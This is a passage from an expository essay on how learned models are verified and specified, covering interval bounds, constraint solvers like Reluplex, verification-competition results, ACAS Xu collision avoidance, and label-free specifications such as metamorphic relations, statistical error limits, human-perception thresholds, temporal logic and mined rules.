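Crook, Morgan and colleagues, in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, show that a computer can in principle check both versions for any type of classifier, under mild assumptions. However, if a different answer appears at the edge of the region, at a distance of exactly δ, but nowhere closer, their procedure for the first version never returns a result, so it isn't a computable oracle in the strict sense. They make no claims about running time and don't intend anyone to implement the procedures. Practical verifiers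 use the structure of neural networks instead.

### Bounding all the outputs at once

One family of methods, *abstract interpretation*, replaces the exact values in a program with a simpler description that covers all of them and perhaps some others. If everything the description covers satisfies φ, the condition that serves as the oracle in a proof, then the program does too.

The simplest description is an interval. Take a network with two inputs and one score:

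score = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁).

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The network answers "class A" if the score is positive and "class B" otherwise. At the point (0.6, 0.2) the score is 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, so the answer is A. To check local robustness in the maximum norm, start with the range of each input and work forward one operation at a time:

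| Quantity | Range for δ = 0.1 | Range for δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.85 |
| *x*₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.05 to 0.45 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.10 to 0.90 |
| *x*₂ − *x*₁ | −0.6 to −0.2 | −0.90 to 0.10 |
| ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.90 |
| ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁) | 0 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Score | 0.2 to 0.6 | −0.10 to 0.90 |

For δ = 0.1 the score never falls below 0.2, which proves that the answer is A at all of the infinitely many points in the square. For δ = 0.25 the interval includes negative scores, but this alone doesn't prove that any point in the square has one, because intervals can be wider than the true range. The point (0.35, 0.45) does have a negative score, 0 − 0.10 = −0.10, so the network answers B there and is not locally robust at (0.6, 0.2) for this δ.

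Interval arithmetic can produce intervals too wide to prove a true property, because it treats each term separately. Suppose the network added its two ReLU terms instead of subtracting them, and we wanted to prove the sum stays below 0.95 on the larger square. Adding the upper limits gives 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00, so the proof fails. But the two terms are never positive at the same time, so the sum never exceeds 0.90.

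Splitting the square in two recovers it. Where *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second term is 0 and the sum is at most 0.90. Where *x*₁ is smaller, the first term is 0 and the sum is at most 0.10. Both parts satisfy the property, so the whole square does. This method is called *branch and bound*.

The best tools in the annual neural network verification contest combine branch and bound with linear bound propagation, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Linear bound propagation limits each quantity with formulas in the inputs instead of fixed numbers, which preserves some of the connections between quantities that intervals lose. Other tools use *zonotopes*, geometric shapes that also track how quantities vary together.

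### Searching for a counterexample

Constraint solving works in the other direction. It describes what a counterexample would look like, then searches for one. For the square with δ = 0.25, the description has three parts:

1. The input is in the region: 0.35 ≤ *x*₁ ≤ 0.85 and −0.05 ≤ *x*₂ ≤ 0.45.
2. The values obey the network: *u* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, *v* = *x*₂ − *x*₁, *p* = ReLU(*u*), *q* = ReLU(*v*) and *s* = *p* − *q*.
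3. The answer is wrong: *s* ≤ 0.

Any set of values that satisfies all three is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

Apart from the ReLUs, everything here is linear, and standard algorithms such as simplex handle linear constraints well. Each ReLU adds a choice between two cases: either *u* ≥ 0 and *p* = *u*, or *u* < 0 and *p* = 0. Two ReLUs give four combinations, and 300 give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. As *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains, the number of combinations the solver has to explore quickly grows exponentially.

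*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues, presents a solver that postpones the choice between each ReLU's two cases. It extends the simplex algorithm so that a ReLU's output may temporarily be wrong for its input. In the example, it might begin with *x*₁ = 0.6, *x*₂ = 0.2, *u* = 0.4, *v* = −0.4, *p* = 0, *q* = 0.1 and *s* = −0.1. These values satisfy every linear constraint, but *p* should be 0.4 and *q* should be 0. The solver repairs such mismatches one at a time, adjusting other values where necessary, until it reaches a real counterexample such as (0.35, 0.45) or finds that there is none. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only when repairs don't resolve the mismatch, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that Reluplex can often avoid splitting.

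Bounds help here too. For δ = 0.1, *u* is at least 0.2 and *v* is at most −0.2, so each ReLU has only one possible case. Then *s* = *u* ≥ 0.2, which contradicts *s* ≤ 0 and completes the proof without case splitting.

*DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex, the predecessor of Marabou, to look for adversarial inputs, describes the procedure as sound and complete. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample, though this can take very long. Interval bounds may do neither.

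### Labels that cannot all be satisfied

Such regions can contradict each other. Suppose a classifier has one input, and the labelled points are 0.40 (class A) and 0.50 (class B). With δ = 0.06, the first point requires A on [0.34, 0.46] and the second requires B on [0.44, 0.56]. Between 0.44 and 0.46 the specification requires both, so no network can satisfy it, even though each label is correct and each region looks reasonable by itself.

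In the maximum norm, this happens whenever two points with different labels are no more than 2δ apart. For pictures, δ = 0.5 is always too large, because a grey picture with every pixel at 0.5 is then inside every region and would need every label. With δ = 8/255, two photographs conflict only if every pixel differs by at most 16/255. That is rare for unrelated photographs, but two consecutive frames of a video could be that close. If one annotator labels the first frame "American crow" and another labels the second "fish crow", the specification contradicts itself. Developers can look for such pairs before verification by measuring the distances between differently labelled points.

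Local robustness without labels can always be satisfied, since a network that gives every input the same answer satisfies it. But if it is required at *every* input, only such networks satisfy it. Any two inputs can be connected by a series of steps shorter than δ, and the answer can't change at any step, so both inputs get the same answer. A useful classifier therefore has to fail local robustness near the boundary between two classes, and someone has to choose the points where it should hold.

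### How little the regions cover

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If each runs from 0 to 1 and δ = 8/255, a region is at most 16/255 wide in each direction, so it fills at most (16/255)³⁰⁷² of the input space. A million regions, even if none of them overlapped, would fill at most

10⁶ × (16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁸⁸.

This figure is less bad than it sounds, because nearly all of the input space is noise, like the static on an untuned television, which a bird classifier does not need to classify correctly. The figure does not measure how many realistic pictures the regions cover.

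A better measure would be the share of the operational profile that falls inside some region. For photographs, that share is probably also tiny. If a camera movement shifts the picture by one pixel, a pixel at the edge of a dark bird against a bright sky might change from 0.2 to 0.9, more than 20 times the permitted change. The picture still shows the same bird but is far outside the region. One benchmark in the 2026 competition defines its regions by camera movement, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another benchmark's proposers, quoted by Ladner and colleagues, say that most existing benchmarks consider only small disturbances around data samples or only part of the possible inputs.

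The obvious response is to make δ larger, but this makes contradictions more likely and good networks harder to train. Goodloe cites strong evidence that classifiers can be robust against adversarial changes or accurate, "but not both". Recent figures suggest a trade-off instead of a strict choice. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with exactly 3,072 values each, using methods meant to make proofs possible:

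| δ used in training and proof | Correct on the original picture | Proved correct throughout the region |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |

At the larger distance, the network misclassified about 43% of the test pictures. It classified another 22% correctly, but the verifier did not prove that the answer held throughout the region around each picture. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.34%, so better verifiers would not help much with this network.

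### Properties that don't need labels

The best-known networks in this field, prototypes for the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, avoid most of these problems. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) describes how such networks are made. Engineers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process and compute a table of the best advice for each situation. The table is too large for some aircraft hardware, so they train a network to imitate it in less memory. The table amounts to a point-based specification for the situations it lists, and no one has an equivalent for birds or pedestrians.

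Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs describing the aircraft's state and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest output. With inputs like these, engineers can state what should happen over a wide range of situations without starting from a labelled point. Genin, Papusha and colleagues give an example in words in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*: if the other aircraft is distant and much slower, do not alert. Engineers can turn this into a formula a verifier can use by specifying ranges of distance and speed.

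The standard benchmark has 45 networks and ten properties. Four properties apply to all the networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 questions. When researchers first tried these questions, some took seconds, others took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools answered all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

The 47 networks that failed would not necessarily cause a collision, because a single input in the range is enough to violate a property, and a property can be stricter than safety requires. Each failure comes with an input that engineers can examine. Julian and colleagues used geometry to work out where each piece of advice is safe, trained networks on a collision-avoidance policy made up for the purpose, and used Reluplex to search for unsafe advice. They found thousands of counterexamples. A network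 can match its table closely on average and still differ from it on inputs where the difference affects safety.

Verification can also prove that a whole encounter between aircraft is safe, rather than checking a single piece of advice. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) used verifiers to bound the network's outputs, then computed every way an encounter could develop if the aircraft's movements stayed within stated limits. It proved some networks safe under those limits and found potentially unsafe encounters when the limits were relaxed. The limits are domain assumptions, and the proof holds only if they are true.

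### A network that had already flown

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) summarises a study by Cofer, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev that applied verification to another collision-avoidance network, this one with no table to imitate. The network had already controlled an aircraft in a flight test with two small planes. It learned through reinforcement in a simulator that rewarded it for returning to its route and penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the other aircraft. It has eight inputs, such as distance and relative heading, two layers of 64 ReLUs, and one output that sets how sharply to turn.

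The study needed a property that Marabou could check, and Marabou accepts only linear constraints on inputs and outputs. The researchers asked what the network does when the two aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. If the distance is then shrinking, the aircraft are about to break the limit. For aircraft at equal speed *v*, the distance changes at the rate

*v* × (cos(β − ψ) − cos(β − *t*)),

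where β is the angle to the other aircraft, ψ the relative heading and *t* the turn made in the next second. Between 0° and 180° a larger angle has a smaller cosine, so the distance shrinks exactly when *t* is greater than ψ. The cosines have gone, and what is left is a linear comparison that Marabou can handle. Since the aircraft can turn by at most 3 degrees a second, the researchers looked only at relative headings between −3 and 3 degrees, where the network's choice makes a difference.

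They tried a range of angles to the other aircraft and found violations at every one. In Cofer's summary, the aircraft does not turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. This is probably because the simulator rarely put the aircraft in exactly this position, so the network had little training there.

The study also compared the network's behaviour with what the researchers expected in six typical encounters, such as a head-on approach, and the network met their expectations in only one. However, Cofer reports that the network always turned away when the aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. The researchers also tested local robustness at five points, checking whether small disturbances could change the direction of the turn, with mixed results. At one point, a change of 0.02 in the rescaled inputs changed a hard left turn into a right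 turn, which could make an aircraft swing back and forth.

These results don't show how often the network would misbehave in flight. Marabou checks whether a bad input exists, not how likely it is, and a distance that shrinks for a moment may grow again a second later. The flight test covered realistic encounters, but only a few of them. The study's properties came from geometry and expectations about flying, so engineers did not have to label any inputs, though they can dispute whether those expectations are right.

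### How far verifiers reach now

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams took part that year. In July 2026 there were 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), where solving a problem means proving the property or finding a counterexample. Its results on six of the benchmarks show what makes a problem hard:

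| Benchmark | Parameters in each network | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| TinyImageNet (small pictures) | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Certified training (small pictures) | not listed | 38 of 60 |
| Vision transformers (small pictures) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

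The tiny vision transformers were among the hardest networks to verify, while the largest network was among the easiest. Transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks, and the proposers had to shrink the transformers to two or three layers to make them manageable. The VGGNet16 problems also vary in how many pixels may change, from one to all of them, and the tools had an average of 20 minutes per problem.

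Four of these solve rates probably understate what verifiers can do, because the proposers chose hard problems. For TinyImageNet, CIFAR-100 and the vision transformers, they removed images that a basic method could already verify. At least half of the certified-training problems had taken α,β-CROWN more than 100 seconds in earlier runs. When Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on all 60,000 problems from the same networks, it timed out on only 5%.

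Verification of language is at an earlier stage. The competition's language benchmark concerns questions such as whether a user is asking a chatbot if it is human. A separate model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only a small classifier that reads the list. Each region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for several paraphrases of one sentence. The best tools found a counterexample in 662 of 1,080 boxes. But a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box, so neither a proof nor a counterexample directly supports a claim about what users type.

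The competition has its own oracle problem, because the organisers usually don't know which properties hold. They can easily check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it, but proofs are harder to check, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT, which came tenth in the main track, claimed proofs for all 200 problems, while the track's winner claimed only 123. No one produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. The claims may all be true, but the benchmark's proposers had filtered out problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools.

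Two other benchmarks were built to catch false claims. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches miss. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty for an incorrect result on the second. Rounding also complicates verification because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run networks. This difference can change an answer very close to a boundary.

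In the long term, the organisers aim to require any tool that claims no counterexample exists to supply a proof that a separate program can check. It would then matter less who or what wrote the verifier. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, was almost as strong as the winner and had no incorrect results on record. Two researchers built it in two months by having Claude Code, an AI coding tool, write the program.

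## What can be specified instead of the right output at each input?

Engineers could state properties for ACAS Xu without labelling any inputs. They can do something similar for other learned models in at least five ways: relate the outputs to each other, limit how often they are wrong, compare the model with people, constrain the system that contains it, or infer rules from data. None of these fixes the right output for every input, so some bad models can satisfy each of them.

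### Relations between outputs

Suppose that a bank uses a learned model to decide on loans. Its staff may be unable to state the right decision for every applicant, but they may agree that if the model refuses somebody, it must also refuse the same person on a lower income. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, use this rule to introduce *k-safety properties*, which a checker tests by looking at *k* runs of a program together. Write *x* for an application and *x*′ for the same application with a lower income. The rule is

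*N*(*x*) = refuse ⇒ *N*(*x*′) = refuse.

The oracle compares two outputs and needs no labels. It rejects only one of the four possible pairs of decisions, a refusal on the higher income and a loan on the lower. If the rule is correct and the model refuses an applicant who earns £40,000 but would lend to the same person on £30,000, at least one of the decisions is wrong, though the oracle doesn't show which. So if a share *v* of the tested pairs break a correct rule, at least *v*/2 of the outputs across all tested pairs are wrong. The test gives no upper limit on the share of wrong outputs, because two wrong outputs can satisfy the rule together.

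Testers call this kind of rule a *metamorphic relation* because it describes how a known change to the input should affect the output. They also use these relations to test ordinary programs that lack an oracle. For example, if a database search for blue cars made after 2020 returns 50 cars, a search for all cars made after 2020 must return at least 50.

The loan rule and local robustness without labels are both 2-safety properties. "The model refuses anyone with no income" is a 1-safety property, because a single run can violate it.

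Christakis and colleagues designed a language, Nomos, for writing these rules. A Nomos specification has a condition on the inputs, some code that runs the model, and a condition on the outputs. One example uses COMPAS, a data set on whether offenders commit further crimes. The test program picks a real record, adds between one and ten felonies, and discards the result if the total exceeds 20. It then runs the model on both records and reports a failure if the model predicts a lower risk for the record with more felonies.

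They trained eight models and wrote 30 properties, then generated 5,000 tests for each property and repeated the whole procedure ten times:

| Data | Model | Properties violated | Tests per run | Distinct failures per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Neural network | 7 of 12 | 60,000 | 960 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Decision tree | 6 of 12 | 60,000 | 295 |
| Credit decisions | Neural network | 6 of 10 | 50,000 | 295 |
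| Credit decisions | Decision tree | 6 of 10 | 50,000 | 287 |
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 1 of 1 | 5,000 | 22 |
| Spoken commands | Neural network | 1 of 1 | 5,000 | 14 |
| Hotel reviews | Neural network | 4 of 4 | 20,000 | 3,288 |
| Moon-landing game | Learned controller | 2 of 2 | 10,000 | 3,459 |

Of the 30 properties, 24 were violated by at least one model. The hotel rules were of the form "adding negative comments to a review must not make its predicted sentiment more positive". If these rules are right, at least 8% of the outputs in the hotel tests were wrong, and the test program established this without being given the correct sentiment of any review.

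A relational specification doesn't always remove the need for labels. For example, a specification may require a model that recognises a blurred digit to recognise the sharp version too, or a model that recognises a spoken command over background noise to recognise it without the noise. The oracle needs the right label to check whether the model recognised the digit or command.

Clinical risk scores provide a second test. The chance that a patient develops diabetes within five years can't be higher than the chance within six. In *Machine Learning with Requirements*, Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023) used British health records to train separate models to predict the risk over each period from one to ten years. With neural networks and with XGBoost, over 99% of patients had at least one predicted risk that fell when the period got longer. With logistic regression and random forests,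 around 20% did. The random forests had the fewest violations but the worst predictive performance at five years, so a model that satisfies the relation more often isn't necessarily more accurate. Giunchiglia and colleagues think the direct harm from this fault is probably limited.

Relations can also help testers decide whether a failure was avoidable. A spacecraft may crash because its controller is badly trained or because no controller could have landed it from that position. In the doctoral thesis *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, which continues the k-safety work, Enişer (2025) looks for avoidable crashes by comparing related situations. In the moon-landing game, lowering the ground gives the controller more time. If the controller lands the craft on the higher ground but crashes it on the lower, the crash was probably avoidable. The game involves chance, so the test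 runs each version ten times with matching random numbers and compares the number of landings. This is a 20-safety property because checking it takes 20 runs.

Enişer also applied the method to models that translate code between programming languages. He tested several models against 38 properties and found violations. One property is that renaming a parameter in the original function must not change how many parameters the translated function has. Even a translator that produced empty functions with the right number of parameters would satisfy this property.

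The loan rule has a simpler loophole. A model that refuses everyone can't violate it, because it never grants a loan on a lower income. Also requiring that an applicant who gets a loan still get it on a higher income wouldn't help, because that is the same rule stated in reverse. To close the loophole, the bank would have to describe some applicants whom the model must accept, which brings back the problem of stating right outputs. Something similar happened in the experiments. Six of the 30 properties held for every model, and Christakis and colleagues found that four of the six held only because the feature in question hardly ever affected the output.

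A relation can also be wrong. If the bank runs a scheme for people on low incomes, somebody may rightly qualify after a pay cut, and the oracle would report a fault where there is none.

When the rules are right, the failures can be useful for training. Christakis and colleagues trained ten moon-landing controllers in the usual way and ten that also practised from positions where tests had exposed faults. In eight of the ten pairs of training runs, the least faulty controller with the extra practice had fewer faults than the least faulty one without it. In the other two pairs, the number of faults was the same.

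### Limits on how often the model errs

A statistical specification permits some wrong outputs but limits their probability:

*P*(*N*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ *p*,

where *x* comes from the operational profile. A company might require its pedestrian detector to have an error rate of at most 0.5%. Unlike the loan rule, this excludes a model that always gives the same answer, unless that answer is nearly always right. In return it needs an oracle that can judge every sampled output, and all the oracle mistakes described earlier affect the result.

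If no test fails, 598 tests are enough to support a limit of 0.5% with 95% confidence. If some fail, testers need a formula that allows for failures. Jin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *AutoSpec*, use one that follows from Hoeffding's inequality. With *n* independent tests and an observed error rate *q*, the true rate is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

*q* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

For 50,000 tests and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.547 percentage points to the observed error rate, so it couldn't confirm a limit of 0.5% even if every test passed. It is this cautious because it holds for any error rate, including those near 50%, where chance has the largest effect. An exact calculation for a fixed number of pass-or-fail tests gives a much tighter limit when errors are rare. If 200 of the 50,000 tests fail, the observed rate is 0.4%. Hoeffding's inequality then limits the true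 rate to about 0.95%, while the exact calculation limits it to about 0.45%.

Neither calculation says who is affected by the errors. Suppose that 1% of the pictures show a child, and that the detector gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Its error rate is

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005,

or 0.5%, which meets the specification. In a million pictures, the detector makes 5,000 errors, all of them about children. This can happen with a perfect oracle and the correct operational profile. The skin-condition models that D'Amour and Heller describe had a milder version of this problem.

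The company could require an error rate of at most 0.5% for children as well. Testing this takes 598 more pictures, all of children, without a failure. If testers can't search for pictures of children and have to rely on a random sample, they will need about 60,000 pictures in total. The number of groups also grows quickly as characteristics are combined. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether it is raining or whether the person is carrying something, define over a million groups, and testing each with 598 pictures would take more than 600 million pictures. The company therefore has to choose which groups to test, and the detector can still fail on a group it left out.

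### What people can still recognise

Local robustness covers only tiny changes to each pixel. Frost on a windscreen or a camera slightly out of focus can change most of a picture and still leave a car in it easy to recognise. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) therefore specify that if a change to a picture does not affect people's decisions, it must not affect the model's either. They measured how much change people tolerate so that this specification could be checked.

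They began with 50 ways of altering a picture, removed those that couldn't represent a hazard or didn't vary continuously, and chose eight of the rest, including frost, blur, brightness and noise. They then needed a common scale. The setting of a brightness control won't do, because the same setting can make a dark picture clearer and a bright one unreadable. Hu and colleagues used a measure called visual information fidelity (VIF), which estimates how much of a picture's visual information survives, and defined the visual change as

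Δᵥ(*x*, *x*′) = 1 − VIF(*x*, *x*′).

A value of 0 means that the picture is no harder to see than before, and 1 means that nothing recognisable is left.

About 2,000 people took part through an online platform. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant said whether it showed a car. For each alteration, Hu and colleagues made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged each picture. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. This produced 80,000 judgements on pictures from ImageNet, and another experiment used the much smaller pictures of CIFAR-10.

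A statistical test then found the amount of visual change at which people's performance dropped. For frost on ImageNet pictures, they remained as accurate as on the originals up to a Δᵥ of 0.84. Their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. For changes in contrast the limits were 0.77 and 0.28. These limits give two requirements for each alteration:

- *Correctness*: within the range that people tolerate, the model is at least as accurate on altered pictures as on the originals. Checking this requires labels.
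- *Consistency*: within that range, the model gives altered pictures the same answer as the originals at least as often as it does for the very mildest alterations. This doesn't require labels.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The failures were more serious for CIFAR-10 models, which lost between 0.8 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, than for ImageNet models, which lost between 0.1 and 0.5.

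The ImageNet models' failures are partly due to a strict test. With added noise, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a drop of 0.45 points with a standard deviation of 0.61. To pass, the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations had to be zero or less, and here it was about 1.45. With the same standard deviation, a model whose accuracy didn't drop would also have failed, since the sum would still be 1.0. The researchers therefore couldn't confirm that the models met the requirement, which is weaker than showing that the models violated it.

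One CIFAR-10 model, RLAT, ranked first of seven on an existing benchmark's pictures with JPEG compression, which discards detail to save space. When Hu and colleagues tested it over the full range of compression that people tolerate, it ranked fifth by loss of accuracy. The benchmark uses only five fixed settings for each type of alteration and included too few of the stronger changes.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 7,718 participants, 14 alterations and 16 object categories. They plotted how performance falls as Δᵥ rises from 0 to 1, with one curve for people and one for each model, and measured the share of the area under the human curve that also lies under the model's curve. No model matched people over the whole range in both accuracy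 and consistency, though a few did slightly better than people at particular levels. The models included DINOv2, which led the standard benchmark at the time, but newer models may do better.

This specification needs a human oracle only to set the limits. A computer can then check any number of models against them. The limits apply only to the task, kind of picture and alterations in the experiment, so a company with different cameras would have to repeat the experiment. Drivers also usually look at the road for longer than 200 milliseconds, so they may tolerate more frost than the participants did.

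The scale is another weak point, because VIF works for changes such as noise and blur but not when the picture shifts or rotates. *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024) compares six other measures of image difference with human vision, and none of them matches it for shifts and rotations.

A classifier that answers "not a car" to every picture satisfies both requirements as Hu and colleagues define them, because its answer never changes and its accuracy is as low on altered pictures as on the originals. More realistically, a detector could satisfy them while missing wheelchair users in every picture, clear or frosty. Hu and colleagues say their requirements cover one aspect of correctness, so they would presumably also require a minimum accuracy on the originals, and checking that again requires labels.

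### The system around the model

Like the error rate, the specifications described so far don't distinguish harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) advise engineers to specify the whole system instead of the learned component if the component is too hard to specify. For example, a car must keep a minimum distance from any other object while it is moving. Engineers can write this specification without defining a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

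Slides by Seshia (2021), *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, give the rule in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about how things change over time. With a minimum distance of 2 metres, it is

**G** (*distance* > 2),

where *distance* is the gap between the car and the nearest object, and **G** ("globally") means that the condition holds at every moment. Another operator, **F** ("finally"), means that a condition holds at some moment. Some versions of the logic allow deadlines, so engineers can also require that whenever an object is within 30 metres, the car starts to brake within half a second.

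Ordinary temporal logic gives a verdict of true or false. *Quantitative* versions, such as signal temporal logic, give a number as well. For the distance rule, the number is the smallest margin during the run:

score = min over all times *t* of (*distance*(*t*) − 2).

If the car never gets closer than 9 metres to anything, the score is 7. If it comes within 2.6 metres, the score is 0.6 and the rule is only just satisfied. At 1.7 metres, the score is −0.3 and the rule is broken. For **F**, the score is the largest value instead of the smallest. A test program can use these numbers to search for failures. It might change the speed of a cyclist in the simulator, keep the changes that lower the score, and continue until the score falls below zero. A true-or-false result would be the same for a near miss and an uneventful drive.

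Seshia describes an experiment on an automatic emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect obstacles. The researchers first replaced the network with a simpler function and analysed the whole system to find where a wrong answer would matter. They then searched those situations for pictures that the network got wrong. Of the several mistakes they found, Seshia marks one as being of no concern and another as a real hazard. He doesn't say in the slides how often hazardous mistakes would occur in traffic.

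In a simulator the oracle is simple, because the program stores every object's position and can calculate the distances. On a real road, the car has to estimate them with its sensors. If the monitor relies on the same network as the car to find obstacles, it won't detect any that the network misses. Somebody must also decide what counts as an object, since few people would want a car to brake hard for a drifting plastic bag.

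A proof or a simulation also covers only the surroundings that engineers have modelled. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry doubt that anyone can even list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. If the model allows every physically possible behaviour, nearly every design fails, because other cars can swerve without warning and cause crashes that no system could avoid. If the model allows too little, the proof may not apply on the road. Seshia and his co-authors suggest working out which assumptions about the surroundings the proof needs and having the car check them as it drives, but they report success only in simple cases.

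A car that never moves satisfies the distance rule. So would a car whose detector reports an obstacle in every picture, provided that the brakes respond. Engineers can exclude both by requiring that the car eventually reach its destination, which is also easy to write in temporal logic. A detector that misses wheelchair users is harder to exclude if the simulated streets, like those in Bennaceur and colleagues' experiments, don't contain any.

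### Rules inferred from the data

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry accept that engineers still need some specification of the component to test it. They think an approximate one may be enough, and suggest using software to infer it from examples, which is called *specification mining*.

AutoSpec, by Jin and colleagues, uses a decision tree to derive a rule for each region of the input space. The tree splits the space with a series of tests, such as whether the first input is above 0.5, chosen to group examples with similar labels. Each resulting region is a box. For a classification task, the rule for a box is the most common label among its examples. For a numerical output, it is a range of one standard deviation either side of their average, and AutoSpec discards ranges that are too wide to be useful. The rules have the same form as the properties used in neural-network verification, so existing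 verifiers can check a model against them.

Jin and colleagues tested the rules on examples that they had held back. "Precision" is the share of examples inside some box whose recorded output agrees with the rules, and "coverage" (which they call recall) compares those agreeing examples with the ones that fall outside every box:

| Task | Number of inputs | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
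| Artificial spiral pattern | 2 | 99.3% | 100% |
| Predicting network speed | 4 | 71.9% | almost 100% |
| Detecting network intrusions | 78 | almost 100% | 100% |
| Directing 5G radio beams | 4,096 | 43.2% | 100% |

For network speed, experts also wrote rules by hand, such as "a speed that has risen steadily will keep rising." These rules had 89.6% precision but only 38.9% coverage. A grid of equal boxes had slightly better precision than AutoSpec and almost the same coverage, but is far too slow for tasks with many inputs. For radio beams, a task with about as many inputs as a small photograph, the rules contradicted more than half of the recorded outputs.

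AutoSpec also uses Hoeffding's inequality to give each rule a statistical guarantee. All its rules passed a check of these guarantees, even for radio beams. This is possible because the guarantee counts an error only when an example is inside the box and contradicts the rule, then divides the number of errors by the number of examples in the *whole* data set. If a box contains 1% of the examples and its rule is wrong for all of them, its accuracy by this measure is 99%. An overall error rate can hide errors on the children in the same way. The inequality also assumes that the rule was fixed before anyone looked at the examples, but AutoSpec calculates each rule's accuracy on the examples that produced it.

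The rules can still expose faults in a model. Jin and colleagues trained a small neural network on the network-speed data and used a verifier to check it against AutoSpec's rules. In one violation, the past speeds rose steadily but the model predicted a sharp fall, departing from a pattern in its own training data.

Goodloe proposes looking for *topological invariants* in the data, which are properties of a shape that stay the same when it bends or stretches, such as the number of separate pieces or holes. Pictures of a cup on a turntable form a closed loop in the space of all pictures, because the last picture matches the first after a full turn. A specification could require a model to preserve that loop without fixing a range for each pixel, as a box does. But these properties don't depend on the names of the classes, so a model that labels every hummingbird a cardinal and every cardinal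 a hummingbird divides the pictures into the same shapes as a correct model.

Inferred rules can correct occasional mistakes in the data they come from, but not mistakes that most of the labels share. Suppose a box contains 100 pictures of young hawks, and annotators labelled three of them "falcon" by accident. The rule inferred for the box is "hawk", so it reveals the three wrong labels. If the annotators instead believed that young hawks were falcons and labelled only three correctly, the rule is "falcon", and it flags the three correct labels as mistakes. A model that has learned the same error would satisfy this rule.

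Correcting a systematic error takes information from another source. Jin and colleagues mention SpecTra, a method that derives specifications from human-designed algorithms for the same task, though many tasks have no such algorithm. People can also write rules from general knowledge. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a set of 22 driving videos in which boxes mark cars, people and traffic lights, each labeled with what it is, what it is doing and where it is. There are 41 possible labels, and 243 handwritten rules define which combinations make sense. For example, a traffic light can't be red and green at once, and it can't move.

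Six models trained on these videos violated one or more rules in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever confidence the researchers required for assigning a label. Some of the training labels also broke the rules, for example by marking a vehicle as driving towards the camera and away from it at the same time. A rule inferred from those labels might have permitted the combination. The handwritten rules forbid it, but they only check whether labels are compatible, so a model that labels every traffic light red and never green satisfies the rule about colours.

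## Can a language model judge outputs or write the specification?

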